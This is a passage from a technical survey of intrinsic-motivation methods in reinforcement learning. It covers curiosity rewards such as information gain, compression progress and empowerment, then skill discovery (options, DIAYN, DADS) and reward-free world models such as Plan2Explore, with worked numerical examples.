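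*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) uses an identity that shows why this reward ignores noise. The expected information gain is the expected surprise of the next state minus the surprise that would remain if the agent knew exactly how the world worked. This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for one random black-or-white pixel, 0 − 0 = 0 bits for a dark room, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the untested switch.

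To compute it exactly, the agent needs a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. This is easy with two worlds but infeasible with camera images, and Hou and colleagues describe the usual approximations as needing a lot of computation and being hard to scale up. The agent also cannot gain information about a regularity that none of the worlds on its list contains.

### Compression progress

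The formula for compression progress resembles the one for learning progress, but it counts bits:

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to record the history h with the compressor p, including the bits for p itself. Schmidhuber insists on testing the old and new compressors on the same history. Suppose the old compressor records 1,000 observations in 500 bits, and the agent then sees 100 random black-or-white pixels. Both compressors need 600 bits for the longer history, so progress is zero. Comparing the old compressor on the old history with the new compressor on the longer one would instead cause the agent to lose 100 points just for seeing the pixels.

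Memorising noise earns no reward because C includes the compressor's own length. Memorising 1,000 bits of noise saves 1,000 bits of corrections but adds about 1,000 bits to the compressor. An agent rewarded only for lower error on stored data would earn reward for memorising the noise. Schmidhuber also suggests a version in which halving the compressor's running time is worth as much as saving one bit.

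The main drawback is the amount of computation required. After a million steps, each calculation of the reward takes two passes through a million observations. Schmidhuber proposes doing some of this work in occasional "sleep" phases, but then the reward arrives long after the actions that produced it, and the learning algorithm has to work out which actions those were. His practical systems tested only part of the history. An agent that chooses its own data might also deliberately generate data on which compression progress is easy.

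### Visit counts, state entropy and empowerment

Other intrinsic rewards do not measure learning at all. A count-based bonus rewards an agent for states it has rarely visited:

r_int = 1 / √(N(s) + 1)

N(s) is the number of earlier visits to state s. The first visit earns 1 point, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. State entropy applies a similar idea to the whole pattern of visits. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, it maximises

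H = −Σ d(s) · log₂ d(s)

which is highest when the agent divides its time evenly between all states. With three rooms, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Both measures take little computation as long as the agent can recognize places it has visited. If it counts rooms, it visits the dark room, the noise room and the pattern room equally often. If it counts images, almost every image in the noise room is new, so it earns close to the maximum reward there on every visit. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called the pseudo-count, which estimates how familiar an observation is from how much the probability a predictor assigns to it rises after one more exposure. A measure that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned can still be an advantage, as it was for the novelty-seeking agents of Gruaz and colleagues when the reward appeared late and without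 warning.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, rewards control. It asks how much an observer could learn about the agent's actions A from a later observation O, if the agent chose its actions to make this as much as possible:

r_int = max [ H(O) − H(O | A) ]

If each of four buttons lights a different lamp, empowerment is 2 bits. If all four light the same lamp, it is zero. Schmidhuber objects that the method requires a good world model instead of leading the agent to one, and that it might prefer random inputs. The second objection seems wrong for noise unrelated to the agent's actions, because such noise raises both terms of empowerment equally and cancels out. But with four different lamps, empowerment stays at 2 bits long after the agent has learned which button lights which lamp, so it gives the agent no reason to leave.

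### Betting on one feature of the outcome

All the error-based systems of the early 1990s had to predict every detail of the next observation. Schmidhuber (1999), in *Artificial curiosity based on discovering novel algorithmic predictability through coevolution*, describes an agent that can choose what to predict. It contains two competing modules, which proceed as follows:

1. The modules agree on an experiment, in the form of a short program. The program carries out some actions and then reduces whatever the agent observes to a simple answer, such as yes or no. Either module can veto it.
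2. Each module predicts the answer. If the predictions agree, there is no bet.
3. If they differ, the system runs the program and checks who was right.
4. The loser pays the winner. In the version that Herrmann and colleagues describe, the winner gets 1 point and the loser −1.
5. The loser learns, for example by becoming a copy of the winner. The modules now agree, so repeating the experiment earns nothing, and they have to look for a new one.

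The question can be about almost anything a program can compute. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the modules bet on whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 when a certain program stops.

Bets take place when both modules are confident about an experiment's result and disagree, which means that at least one of them has something to learn. Suppose that each module loses 0.05 points whenever an experiment is run. If one module is 90 per cent sure of yes and the other is 80 per cent sure of no, they expect to gain 0.75 and 0.55 points respectively, and both accept the bet. If the question is how a fair coin will land and both know it is fair, each expects to lose 0.05 points, and both decline. If both are 99 per cent sure of yes, whichever bet on no would expect to lose more than a point, so there is no bet. A module may start out with confident but false beliefs about noise.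 Over many bets its wins and losses will roughly cancel, but it will still lose 0.05 points each time, so it will learn to decline.

Because the program reduces the observation to an answer, the agent can ignore unpredictable detail. For example, a screen might show 1,000 random black-or-white pixels, with a lamp above it that comes on when the agent presses a button. A model that has to predict everything must predict 1,001 bits, of which it can learn only one, so learning how the lamp works hardly changes its total error. The modules can instead agree on a program that presses the button, checks only the lamp and reports whether it is on, so they don't have to predict the pixels.

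In one of Schmidhuber's simulations, this kind of betting also helped an agent collect external reward sooner. But if both modules are wrong in the same way, no bet will expose the error. The agent also has to search a space of programs, which is far larger than the set of available actions.

Herrmann and colleagues rebuilt the idea with modern neural networks. Their controller designs an experiment by writing the weights of another small network, which acts until its "halt" output passes 0.5 and then gives a yes-or-no result. Before the experiment runs, a model estimates the probability of yes. A small penalty for every time step steers the controller towards the simplest experiments whose results the model cannot yet predict well. If physical actions are penalised more heavily than computation, these may be pure thought experiments, with no action in the world. The team tested the parts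 separately. In a simulated force field, where an agent earned 100 points at a goal and lost 0.1 at every step, the invented experiments helped it find the goal. Prediction error was a safe intrinsic reward there because the environment was deterministic. The team used information gain only for the thought experiments.

### The alarm and the display

Noise is a problem even for an agent that fully understands it. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, the agent either inspects the machine and learns whether the alarm will ever ring, or plays with the random display forever. It can hear the alarm in either mode. It initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

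Viteri and colleagues call one way of acting better exploration than another if its records could be used to simulate the other's, whichever world the agent is in. An agent that inspected can fake the records of one that played by generating random digits from the known probabilities and copying down when the alarm rang. An agent that skipped the inspection can't do the reverse, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. The agent can only guess what the inspection would have revealed, and in the worst case its guess is no better than a coin toss.

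Several familiar rewards nevertheless favour the display, for different reasons:

- The count-based bonus pays for variety. After inspection, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, whereas the display keeps producing all four possible symbols. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.
- Surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to an observation, pays for randomness. The first observation is worth two bits in either mode, but only the display goes on to pay one bit each time it lights up.
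- Empowerment pays because the agent's buttons affect the digit on the display. After inspection, the display is blank and the buttons do nothing.

Maximising state entropy fails in a separate example with three states, where the best policy goes to an uninformative random state and stays there.

Rewards for changes in belief all favour inspection, provided that the agent values later rewards less than earlier ones. They differ in another example, where the agent has to find out four independent yes-or-no facts, so that there are 16 possible worlds. It can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other measures of the change in belief. One adds up the squared changes in the probabilities (the Brier reward), one the squared changes in their square roots (Hellinger), and one the absolute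 changes. The total rewards work out as follows:

| Reward | All four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last two rewards favour the agent that learns less, because that agent changes its beliefs more often. Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected total depends only on the agent's beliefs at the beginning and the end. Splitting one discovery into several small ones therefore earns no extra reward.

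Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and the Brier reward both rise with every strict improvement in exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each a probability above zero, and later rewards count in full. With infinitely many worlds, the guarantee can fail. In the alarm environment, an agent that waits forever gains two bits on average whether it inspected or not, so the total does not distinguish the two choices. They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but no general method can compute it.

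The results for compression progress are less complete. Viteri and colleagues found a two-button example in which maximising compression progress can lead to worse exploration if the designer fixes the compressor's language before the set of possible worlds is chosen. They leave open what happens when the compressor knows that set.

These results apply to agents that maximise their reward perfectly. A real learner may find the inspection by accident, or fail to find it even when its reward favours inspecting. The criterion also treats all knowledge alike, but the agent that spent its time playing might be better prepared for a later task that depended on pressing the display's buttons quickly.

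### Free energy and the dark room

Schmidhuber's dark-room objection to Friston applies to an agent whose only reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to its current state. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe two ways to avoid this problem.

Friston and his colleagues answer that an organism has built-in expectations about its own condition. An animal that expects to be fed and warm is surprised by a long stay in an empty dark room. This answer works for animals, but an agent in an exploration phase may have no such expectations.

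The other reply is that an agent should minimise the free energy it expects in the future. For a plan of action, this quantity is

G = −(how well the outcomes fit the agent's preferences) − (expected information gain about the current state) − (expected information gain about how the world works)

Because of the minus signs, an agent that minimises G seeks information. If the agent has no preferences, a familiar dark room scores 0 and a room with the untested switch scores −1. The agent leaves the dark room because the other score is lower. The reply succeeds because of the information gain term, a quantity Schmidhuber's group had already used as a reward in 1995.

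The two approaches still differ once the agent has learned everything. An agent that seeks only information gain then earns nothing anywhere and has no reason to prefer one room to another. Furutanpey and Dustdar add a penalty for randomness:

r_int = (expected information gain) − λ · (surprise that learning cannot remove)

With λ = 0.1, the untested switch is worth 1 point, the dark room 0, and a familiar screen showing ten random bits −1. The agent tries the switch first and then goes to the dark room. The penalty could also keep it away from useful places. If it could learn two bits in a room with thirty bits of noise, the room would be worth 2 − 3 = −1. To reduce this risk, the method relaxes the penalty when the states that soon follow are expected to provide more information.

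Furutanpey and Dustdar had to replace information gain with a simpler measure, visit counts over the part of the state that the agent can control. They had planned to estimate information gain from disagreement between several networks, but the networks became so alike that their disagreement shrank to about one part in ten million. Counting visits is easy in their test environments, which are ten-by-ten grids, because an agent can easily tell when it has returned to the same square. With camera images, it would be much harder to decide which observations count as the same state.

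## How are behaviours learned from curiosity reused to earn reward?

Once a robot arm driven by curiosity has learned to lift a cube, its world model can soon predict the result, so the intrinsic reward for lifting falls and the arm moves on to other behaviours. Training the same neural network on these new behaviours gradually overwrites the old ones. If a later task requires lifting, the arm may have to learn it again from the beginning, unless it kept the behaviour in some form.

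In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes with prediction error as their only reward. One was an arm with two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. It pushed the cubes around and learned to push them up the slopes, where they were easier to pick up. After about 15,000 episodes it handled mostly the red cube and began to lift it for sustained periods, and after 25,000 it no longer needed the slopes. It was carrying cubes out of the work area at about 40,000 episodes, balancing them on their edges at 70,000, and trying to move both at once after 80,000.

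The other robot, a humanoid, first learned to keep its balance, because each episode ended when it was about to fall, and its intrinsic reward ended too. Later it swung its arms to take bigger steps, stood on one foot and sat down. After about 55,000 episodes it returned to walking, now with quick turns. Some behaviours therefore return when curiosity leads to a new variation on them, but the behaviour required for a task is not guaranteed to be available at the time.

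### Snapshots of a curious policy

The simplest remedy is to save copies. Groth and colleagues stored the policy network every 100 episodes, which makes about 1,000 copies per run. Each copy still does whatever the robot was doing at the time. They then trained the arm to lift the red cube for external reward:

1. They picked five copies at random from one period of the curious run and froze them.
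2. They added a new policy with random weights.
3. A higher-level controller combined the six policies, so that the frozen ones could bring the arm into situations from which the new one could learn.

For comparison, another agent learned to lift with extra rewards that engineers had designed for reaching and moving the red cube. Groth and colleagues ran each version five times. They found that, over 60,000 episodes, the arm learned fastest with copies from episodes 10,000 to 20,000. Copies from episodes 20,000 to 30,000 also gave a large boost, about the same as the hand-designed rewards. They report no such boost for copies from the first 10,000 episodes, when the arm was still mostly pushing cubes around.

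The test favoured the saved copies because the curious arm had already lifted the red cube during the periods that supplied the best ones, so some copies may have come close to solving the task. The comparison suggests that saved behaviours can replace hand-designed rewards, but it does not show how much time they save, because it included no agent that learned to lift without any help. Producing the copies also took up to 30,000 episodes. Groth and colleagues scored the humanoid's copies for walking but did not use them to teach it a new task. They also leave open how an agent could tell which of its 1,000 copies are worth keeping.

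### Options for surprising events

Singh and colleagues' playroom agent avoids overwriting because it learns each skill separately, as an option. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy, and a rule for when to stop. The option for turning on the light can start in any state from which the agent has learned to reach the switch, and it stops when the light comes on. Its policy picks each action according to the current state instead of replaying fixed movements, so it still works if the eye and hand start somewhere else.

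In the playroom, the agent can use an object when its eye and hand are both on it. The blue block starts the music and the red one stops it, and a block moves to a neighbouring square when pressed. A kicked ball rolls towards a marker that the agent has placed. If it hits the bell, the bell rings once and also moves. The designers told the agent in advance that changes in light and sound are interesting, but not how to cause them. Learning works as follows:

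1. The agent acts at random. The first time an interesting event happens, it creates an option for bringing that event about, and a model that predicts what the option will lead to.
2. Each time the event happens, the agent receives the intrinsic reward r_int = τ · (1 − P), where P is the probability that the option's model gave to the event and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a completely unexpected event earns 1 point, and one that the model expected with 90 per cent probability earns 0.1.
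3. The reward makes the agent try to repeat the event, and this practice improves both the option and its model.
4. As the model improves, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. It can now call the option as if it were a single action, including from inside other options.

The intrinsic reward affects only what the agent chooses to practise. Each option has its own estimates, which depend on reaching its own event, so the option for turning on the light remains intact when the agent loses interest in the light. The robot arm lacked this separation because it used one network both to follow its curiosity and to store its skills.

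The agent learned to control the light first and the more complicated events later. It kept using the switch after the intrinsic reward had faded because it needed the light for other things. Once it had the simpler skills, it learned to make the monkey cry out relatively quickly. Learning all this still took millions of actions, even though the room was very small.

Singh and colleagues then compared two agents that earned external reward only for the monkey's cry. Both started without any skills, but one also received intrinsic reward. Over 100 repetitions, that agent needed clearly fewer steps between cries.

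The designers made this easier by defining light and sound as interesting, because the monkey's cry depends on both. If they had chosen the positions of the blocks instead, the agent might have filled its memory with ways to nudge blocks. Soni and Singh, in *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, took the algorithm from simulation to a robot dog. Vigorito and Barto (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Hierarchical Skill Learning in Structured Environments*, moved closer to Schmidhuber's idea of learning progress. Their agent explores so as to learn the environment's dynamics as fast as possible, and builds new skills from existing ones.

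### From separate skills to the monkey's cry

The 14 steps that make the monkey cry out divide into four skills, each of which the agent can learn for its own sake:

| Skill | Steps inside it | Room afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | Find the switch, move the hand there, press (3) | Light, silent |
| Turn on the music | Find the blue block, move the hand there, press (3) | Light, music |
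| Turn off the light | Find the switch, move the hand there, press (3) | Dark, music |
| Ring the bell | Find the bell, place the marker, find the ball, move the hand there, kick (5) | Dark, music, bell: the monkey cries out |

The order matters because the two blocks look alike in the dark. If the agent can choose from nine single actions and these four skills, there are 13⁴ = 28,561 possible sequences of four choices, compared with about 23 trillion sequences of 14 single actions. An agent with the skills is therefore much more likely to find the right order by chance.

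The agent also learns faster from its successes when it uses skills. After the first cry, it raises its estimate of the future reward for ringing the bell when the room is dark and the music is on. The next time it turns off the light with the music playing, it reaches a state with a high estimate, so it raises the estimate for turning off the light too. In the simplest form of Q-learning, each success extends this by one earlier choice, so the agent needs four successes to raise the estimate for the first choice in the sequence if it uses skills, and 14 if it uses single actions.

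Skills can also use other skills. If the agent starts the music option in the dark, that option can first call the light option, which leaves the agent only three choices to make. Singh and colleagues inspected the policy for making the monkey cry and confirmed that it used other skills in this way. Because each option responds to the current state, the combined behaviour still works when the blocks and bell have moved, whereas an agent repeating a fixed sequence of movements might press an empty square.

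### Skills that are easy to tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, did without a list of interesting events. Their method, DIAYN, gives the agent a fixed number of skills, say 20, which all behave alike at first. At the start of each episode it picks one at random. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses which skill is running. The agent's reward is

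r_int = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill, here 1/20. If the discriminator can only guess, the reward is zero. If it is certain and correct, the reward is log 20, or about 3. The skills therefore spread out into different states.

The agent stores all 20 skills in a single network that takes the skill's number as input. Training keeps revisiting every skill, so the skills don't overwrite one another as the robot arm's behaviours did. For a new task, the agent can try all the skills, pick the one that earns the most external reward, and train it further. It can also train a controller that picks one of the skills every few steps.

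A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to visit five points in a fixed order and earned external reward only on reaching each one. The ant did better with a controller that chose a skill every 100 steps than with two standard learning methods or one with an exploration bonus. Training a single skill further also sped up learning in three simulated robots. However, Eysenbach and colleagues left the exploration steps out of that comparison, arguing that these steps may be free or serve many tasks.

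Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, also required the effects of a skill to be predictable. Their method, DADS, learns a model q(s′|s, z) of the next state s′ when skill z runs in state s, and pays

r_int = log [ q(s′|s, z) / (average of q(s′|s, z′) over random skills z′) ]

If the model gives the outcome a probability of 0.8 under the current skill and an average of 0.2 under random skills, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A familiar outcome that every skill produces earns log 1 = 0. Pure noise also earns 0, because the model predicts it equally badly for every skill.

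The agent stores the model along with the skills, so it can plan. It imagines several sequences of skills, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the external reward it would collect. It then runs the first skill of the best sequence for a few steps and plans again. The method is zero-shot, meaning it needs no practice on the task. The ant reached goals more successfully with it than with a standard planning method trained on the same goal.

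In a sparse version of the task, the ant earned 1 point for being close to the goal and nothing otherwise. An agent trained directly on reaching such goals could not navigate to them, but planning with skills worked about as well as it did with frequent rewards, up to a distance of about 20 metres. However, the planner could calculate the reward for any position it predicted, so it effectively had the goal's location. The playroom agent had no such information about what makes the monkey cry out.

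### Goals the agent sets itself

An agent can also keep a record of everything it has tried. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe the method behind the robot that learned to move a ball with a joystick and a toy crane. For every attempt, the robot stores the situation at the start, the movement it made and the outcome. A movement consists of 32 numbers that control four joints of its arm for five seconds. The robot then repeats this loop:

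1. It chooses a goal, with a preference for the kinds of goal on which it is making the most progress.
2. It uses its memory to find the movement most likely to achieve that goal.
3. It tries this movement, usually with some variation.
4. It stores the outcome, whether or not it reached the goal.

A failed attempt at one goal can be a good start on another. Suppose a robot's goal is to move the ball by a displacement g, and the actual displacement o scores e^(−‖g − o‖²), which is 1 for a perfect result. The robot tries to push the ball two units to the right but knocks it one unit to the left. This scores e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. If its goal is later to move the ball one unit to the left and one forwards, the same attempt scores e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The robot can calculate this new score from memory, without moving again.

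When someone sets a new task, the robot can search its records in the same way. A slower learning method can also use these records to train a network that proposes a movement for any goal. Forestier and colleagues found that the robot could learn complex skills, such as using one tool to operate another, more efficiently by practising many kinds of goal than by practising only those skills. Engineers specified the kinds of goal for this robot, whereas Schmidhuber's PowerPlay also searches for new tasks.

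Several recent agents built on language models also set their own goals, and store skills as files. In *GenericAgent* (2026), a timer prompts the agent to explore every six minutes when it has no tasks waiting. The agent scores possible goals by whether they would fill gaps in its collection, improve skills it uses often, have practical value, or involve something new. In *SkillHarness* (2026), an agent that operates a computer proposes goals its existing skills don't cover, and stores each new skill with limits on when it is safe to use.

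The agents in *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) store written advice, working code and records of earlier attempts. For a new task, an agent reads short descriptions of its skills and copies the most relevant skills into its workspace. With most of the language models tested, agents succeeded on the first attempt more often this way than when skills were chosen by fixed rules.

Separate files largely solve the problem of overwriting. But a language model has already learned from human writing what people tend to find useful, so these agents do not depend on curiosity alone to find useful skills. *SIMA 2* (2025) is even further from reward-free exploration, because another model scored its agent's attempts as it practised in a video game. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent succeeded at less than a quarter at first and eventually at all of them.

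### A policy for any new reward

All the methods so far store particular behaviours. Another approach is to store where behaviours lead, so that an agent can work out how much reward they would earn under any new reward function. Suppose that an agent at a junction can follow one of two policies, and has learned how often each will take it to three rooms, with later visits counting for less:

| Policy | Kitchen | Hall | Garden |
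|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 6 |

If the reward is 1 point for each step in the garden, the left policy is worth 0 and the right policy is worth 6. If the reward is 1 point for each step in the kitchen and −1 for each step in the hall, the left policy is worth 4 and the right policy is worth −4. The agent can choose between them without further practice. Researchers call such a table of expected visits a successor measure.

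Large environments have too many states for a table with an entry for each one. Successor features replace the states with a short list of properties, such as "the music is on". The agent learns how much of each property a policy will bring about, and represents a new reward as a weighted sum of the properties. Some rewards can't be represented this way. For the monkey's cry, no weighting of darkness, music and bell gives 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise, so the agent would need an extra property for the combination. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* that a designer has to supply the list in advance unless the agent learns it by one of several methods.

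Forward–backward representations avoid this restriction. The agent learns two networks, F and B, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the expected visits to state s′ after action a in state s:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

Here z is another list of numbers, which identifies one policy out of a whole family. The value of an action is the expected visits to each state times the reward there, added up over all states:

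Σ r(s′) · M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ r(s′) · B(s′)

The last sum depends only on the reward. The agent calculates it once, uses it as z, and then always takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z. If F and B were perfect, this policy would be the best possible for any reward. In practice, the two lists have a limited length and the agent has seen only some of the environment. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites tests in which the method did better than successor features in a wider range of settings.

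*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the training "pseudo reward-free" because it uses many values of z, each representing a possible reward. The agent needs no external reward to learn F and B, but it needs some information about the reward before it can act. It usually estimates z from a sample of states whose rewards it knows. If those rewards are all zero, as they might well be when reward is sparse, z is also zero and every action looks equally good. The method is therefore better suited to goals that are described to the agent than to rewards it has to find.

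Curiosity can affect which data the agent learns from. In the standard setting, described in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent learns from a fixed collection of experiences. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the agent can make errors when it evaluates actions this collection doesn't cover. Armengol Urpí and colleagues instead have the agent explore where its representation is uncertain. They train several versions of F, find a policy whose estimated value varies most among them, and run it to collect new data. In simulated control tasks, this method needed considerably less data than other exploration methods. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies exploration for forward–backward learning, aiming to transfer policies from simulation to real robots.

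### Learning from curious copies

Storing skills has a price. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that training skills in advance uses up a lot of data, and that an agent which acts only through skills loses fine control. They also prove that in a common family of methods, which adjust a policy directly in the direction of more reward, the adjustment shrinks towards zero as reward becomes rarer. Their alternative stores no skills. It looks for a base policy that a few rounds of curious learning will turn into a policy that earns external reward:

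1. Make one copy of the base policy for each of several intrinsic rewards.
2. Train each copy on its own intrinsic reward for five updates.
3. Measure how much external reward each copy earns.
4. Use the chain rule of calculus to work out how a change in the base policy would have affected these results.
5. Change the base policy accordingly, with more weight on the more successful copies, and start again.

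Copy k gets a weight proportional to e^(J/τ), where J is its external reward and a smaller τ gives the best copies a larger share of the weight. If two copies earn 0.8 and 0.2 and τ is 0.2, their weights are about 95 and 5 per cent. The agent's final policy is the best of the copies, after its curious updates.

Cho and Tran tested this in nine environments with sparse rewards, mostly mazes, with ten runs each. The intrinsic rewards encouraged the copies to spread out. The method had the best final results in seven environments and tied with one or two others in the remaining two. An agent that used the same intrinsic rewards to train skills in advance learned more slowly in every environment. It failed completely at reaching a point with a robot arm, which requires fine control, while the new method learned this task well. These comparisons count all the data, including the data used to construct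 the intrinsic rewards and train the skills. Simpler methods without intrinsic reward sometimes learned with less data, but usually ended up with worse policies.

When Cho and Tran replaced the intrinsic reward with the output of a random network, results became worse in one maze but stayed about the same in another, although they varied more. Part of the benefit may therefore come from sending copies in several consistent directions, whether or not there is anything to learn there. External reward is available throughout, so the experiments do not test a reward-free exploration phase. If none of the copies finds the reward, step 4 gives the base policy no direction in which to change.

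### Are distinguishable skills useful?

An agent can earn the full DIAYN reward with useless skills, such as twenty ways of standing still at slightly different angles, if the discriminator can tell them apart. To address this, Eysenbach and colleagues add a reward for acting as randomly as possible, because skills must differ more to remain distinguishable when actions are random.

This may not be enough. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that agents trained by earlier methods often stop at simple skills because nothing encourages them to learn harder ones. Their method gives larger rewards for changes that the agent's current skills can't easily bring about. In simulation, robots trained this way learned to move objects as well as their own bodies, and the method clearly outperformed the earlier ones. Pappalardo's finding that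 practising self-set goals prepared agents better than DIAYN also supports this view.

Skills can also be distinguishable but too erratic to combine. Sharma and colleagues found that repeating the same DIAYN skill took the ant to widely varying places. A controller could not learn to reach a goal by combining these skills, but the same kind of controller succeeded with DADS skills. However, favouring predictable skills discourages behaviours such as flips, whose landings are hard to predict. An agent that needed a flip later would have to learn it then.

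Barto, Singh and Chentanez reply in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* that not every skill has to be useful. Later tasks will show which ones are valuable, so intrinsic reward only has to supply good candidates without missing too many. There is evidence that it can. In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, some DIAYN skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. But each useless skill still enlarges the search.

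Designers can reduce the number of useless skills by specifying which differences matter. The ant did better on the five points when Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's body. Sharma and colleagues gave both DIAYN and DADS a similar hint in their navigation tests. Such hints suit navigation tasks, but they also give the agent information about its future goals, which it is not supposed to have during exploration.

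## How does a world model built without reward speed up later tasks?

A world model lets an agent predict the effects of its actions, so the agent can work out behaviours it has never tried. This makes the model more flexible than a stored skill, which helps only with tasks that call for that behaviour. For example, a robot that has learned how its legs push against the floor could practise running in predicted sequences of movements, called imagined trajectories, before it runs for real.

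### From exploring to acting

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced an agent called Plan2Explore, and later studies still use its basic recipe. The agent sees its surroundings only through small camera images. It explores as follows:

1. It records a few episodes of random actions.
2. It trains a world model on all its recordings. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.
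3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined trajectories. The policy earns intrinsic reward for reaching states where the model is uncertain.
4. It runs this policy in the real environment, adds the results to its recordings and returns to step 2.

When exploration ends, the agent receives the reward function for a task and continues:

5. It works out how much external reward each recorded moment would have earned, and trains a reward predictor on these values.
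6. It trains a new policy on imagined trajectories, using the predicted rewards.
7. It acts. In the zero-shot version, it has had no practice on the task by this point. In the few-shot version, it adds its attempts to the recordings and keeps training.

Step 5 helps the agent a lot because the agent learns the reward for everything it has already seen without any trial and error. But if none of the recorded moments would have earned a reward, the predictor learns that the reward is zero everywhere, and there is no reward to train the new policy on. The agent therefore still has to come across rewarding states while it explores.

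For the intrinsic reward in step 3, the agent trains five small networks to predict features of the next image. They start with different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations. The reward is the variance of their predictions μₖ around the average prediction μ̄:

r_int = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

K is the number of networks. If they predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some feature, the reward is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. After training on the observed outcome, they might predict 2.9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.1, and the reward falls to 0.005.

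Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from information gain. They treat the five networks as five possible models of the world and assume that each has the same fixed amount of noise. The uncertainty that learning cannot remove is then the same everywhere, so the agent gains the most information where the networks' predictions differ most.

Because the agent can calculate disagreement for imagined states, it can plan a route to places it has never visited. A version that could look only one step beyond its recorded experience scored an average of 259 on eight tasks after a short period of practice, compared with 644 for the full method.

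### How close does it come to an agent trained on the task?

The tests used simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker and a pole on a cart. Each task had a maximum score of 1,000. Sekar and colleagues compared Plan2Explore with Dreamer, an agent that learns the same kind of world model but receives the task's reward from the start. In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million steps. In the few-shot test, it explored for 1 million steps and then practised for 150,000. Dreamer trained on each task for the same total number of steps as Plan2Explore.

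| How the agent collected data | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Learning the task itself (Dreamer) | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore thus reached 81 per cent of Dreamer's average without practice and 92 per cent with it. On the eight few-shot tasks alone, its zero-shot average was 637. For these tasks, 150,000 steps of practice therefore raised the average about as much as 2.5 million extra steps of exploration.

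The averages combine tasks with very different results. Without practice, Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop (433 to 337), but scored far lower at making a four-legged robot walk (183 to 921). On three tasks that involve turning an object with a finger, random actions produced better data than curiosity. Each experiment had only three runs.

In the few-shot test, both agents used 1.15 million steps for a single task, so exploring first saved no steps. It saves steps when the same body is used for several tasks, because they can share one exploration phase. Three tasks would take 1.45 million steps this way, compared with 3.45 million if a separate Dreamer agent learned each one, although the scores would probably be somewhat lower with shared exploration.

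A world model trained on data from one task is less useful for other tasks than one trained on data from exploration. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, then used its world model for running backwards and for flipping in either direction. The agent did about as badly as one that had collected data at random, while Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks.

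### Which parts should the agent keep?

After exploring, the agent has a world model, an exploration policy and value estimates, which predict how much reward will follow from each state. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) tested which of these to carry over to later tasks. The agents explored for 2 million frames and then had 100,000 frames to learn each of 12 tasks with three simulated robots.

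Keeping the world model helped most. Keeping the value estimates was consistently harmful, because they predict an intrinsic reward that the later task doesn't use. Keeping the exploration policy helped the two walking robots, which earned reward for almost any progress, but it hindered learning for a robot arm with sparse rewards, probably because the policy kept moving the arm away from its starting position and past the target.

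An agent with a world model but no exploration phase reached 28 per cent of a reference score set by agents trained on the tasks. Exploring first with Plan2Explore raised this to 77 per cent, and an improved way of exploring, adapting and planning raised it to 94 per cent. An agent that explored by disagreement but learned no world model reached only 39 per cent.

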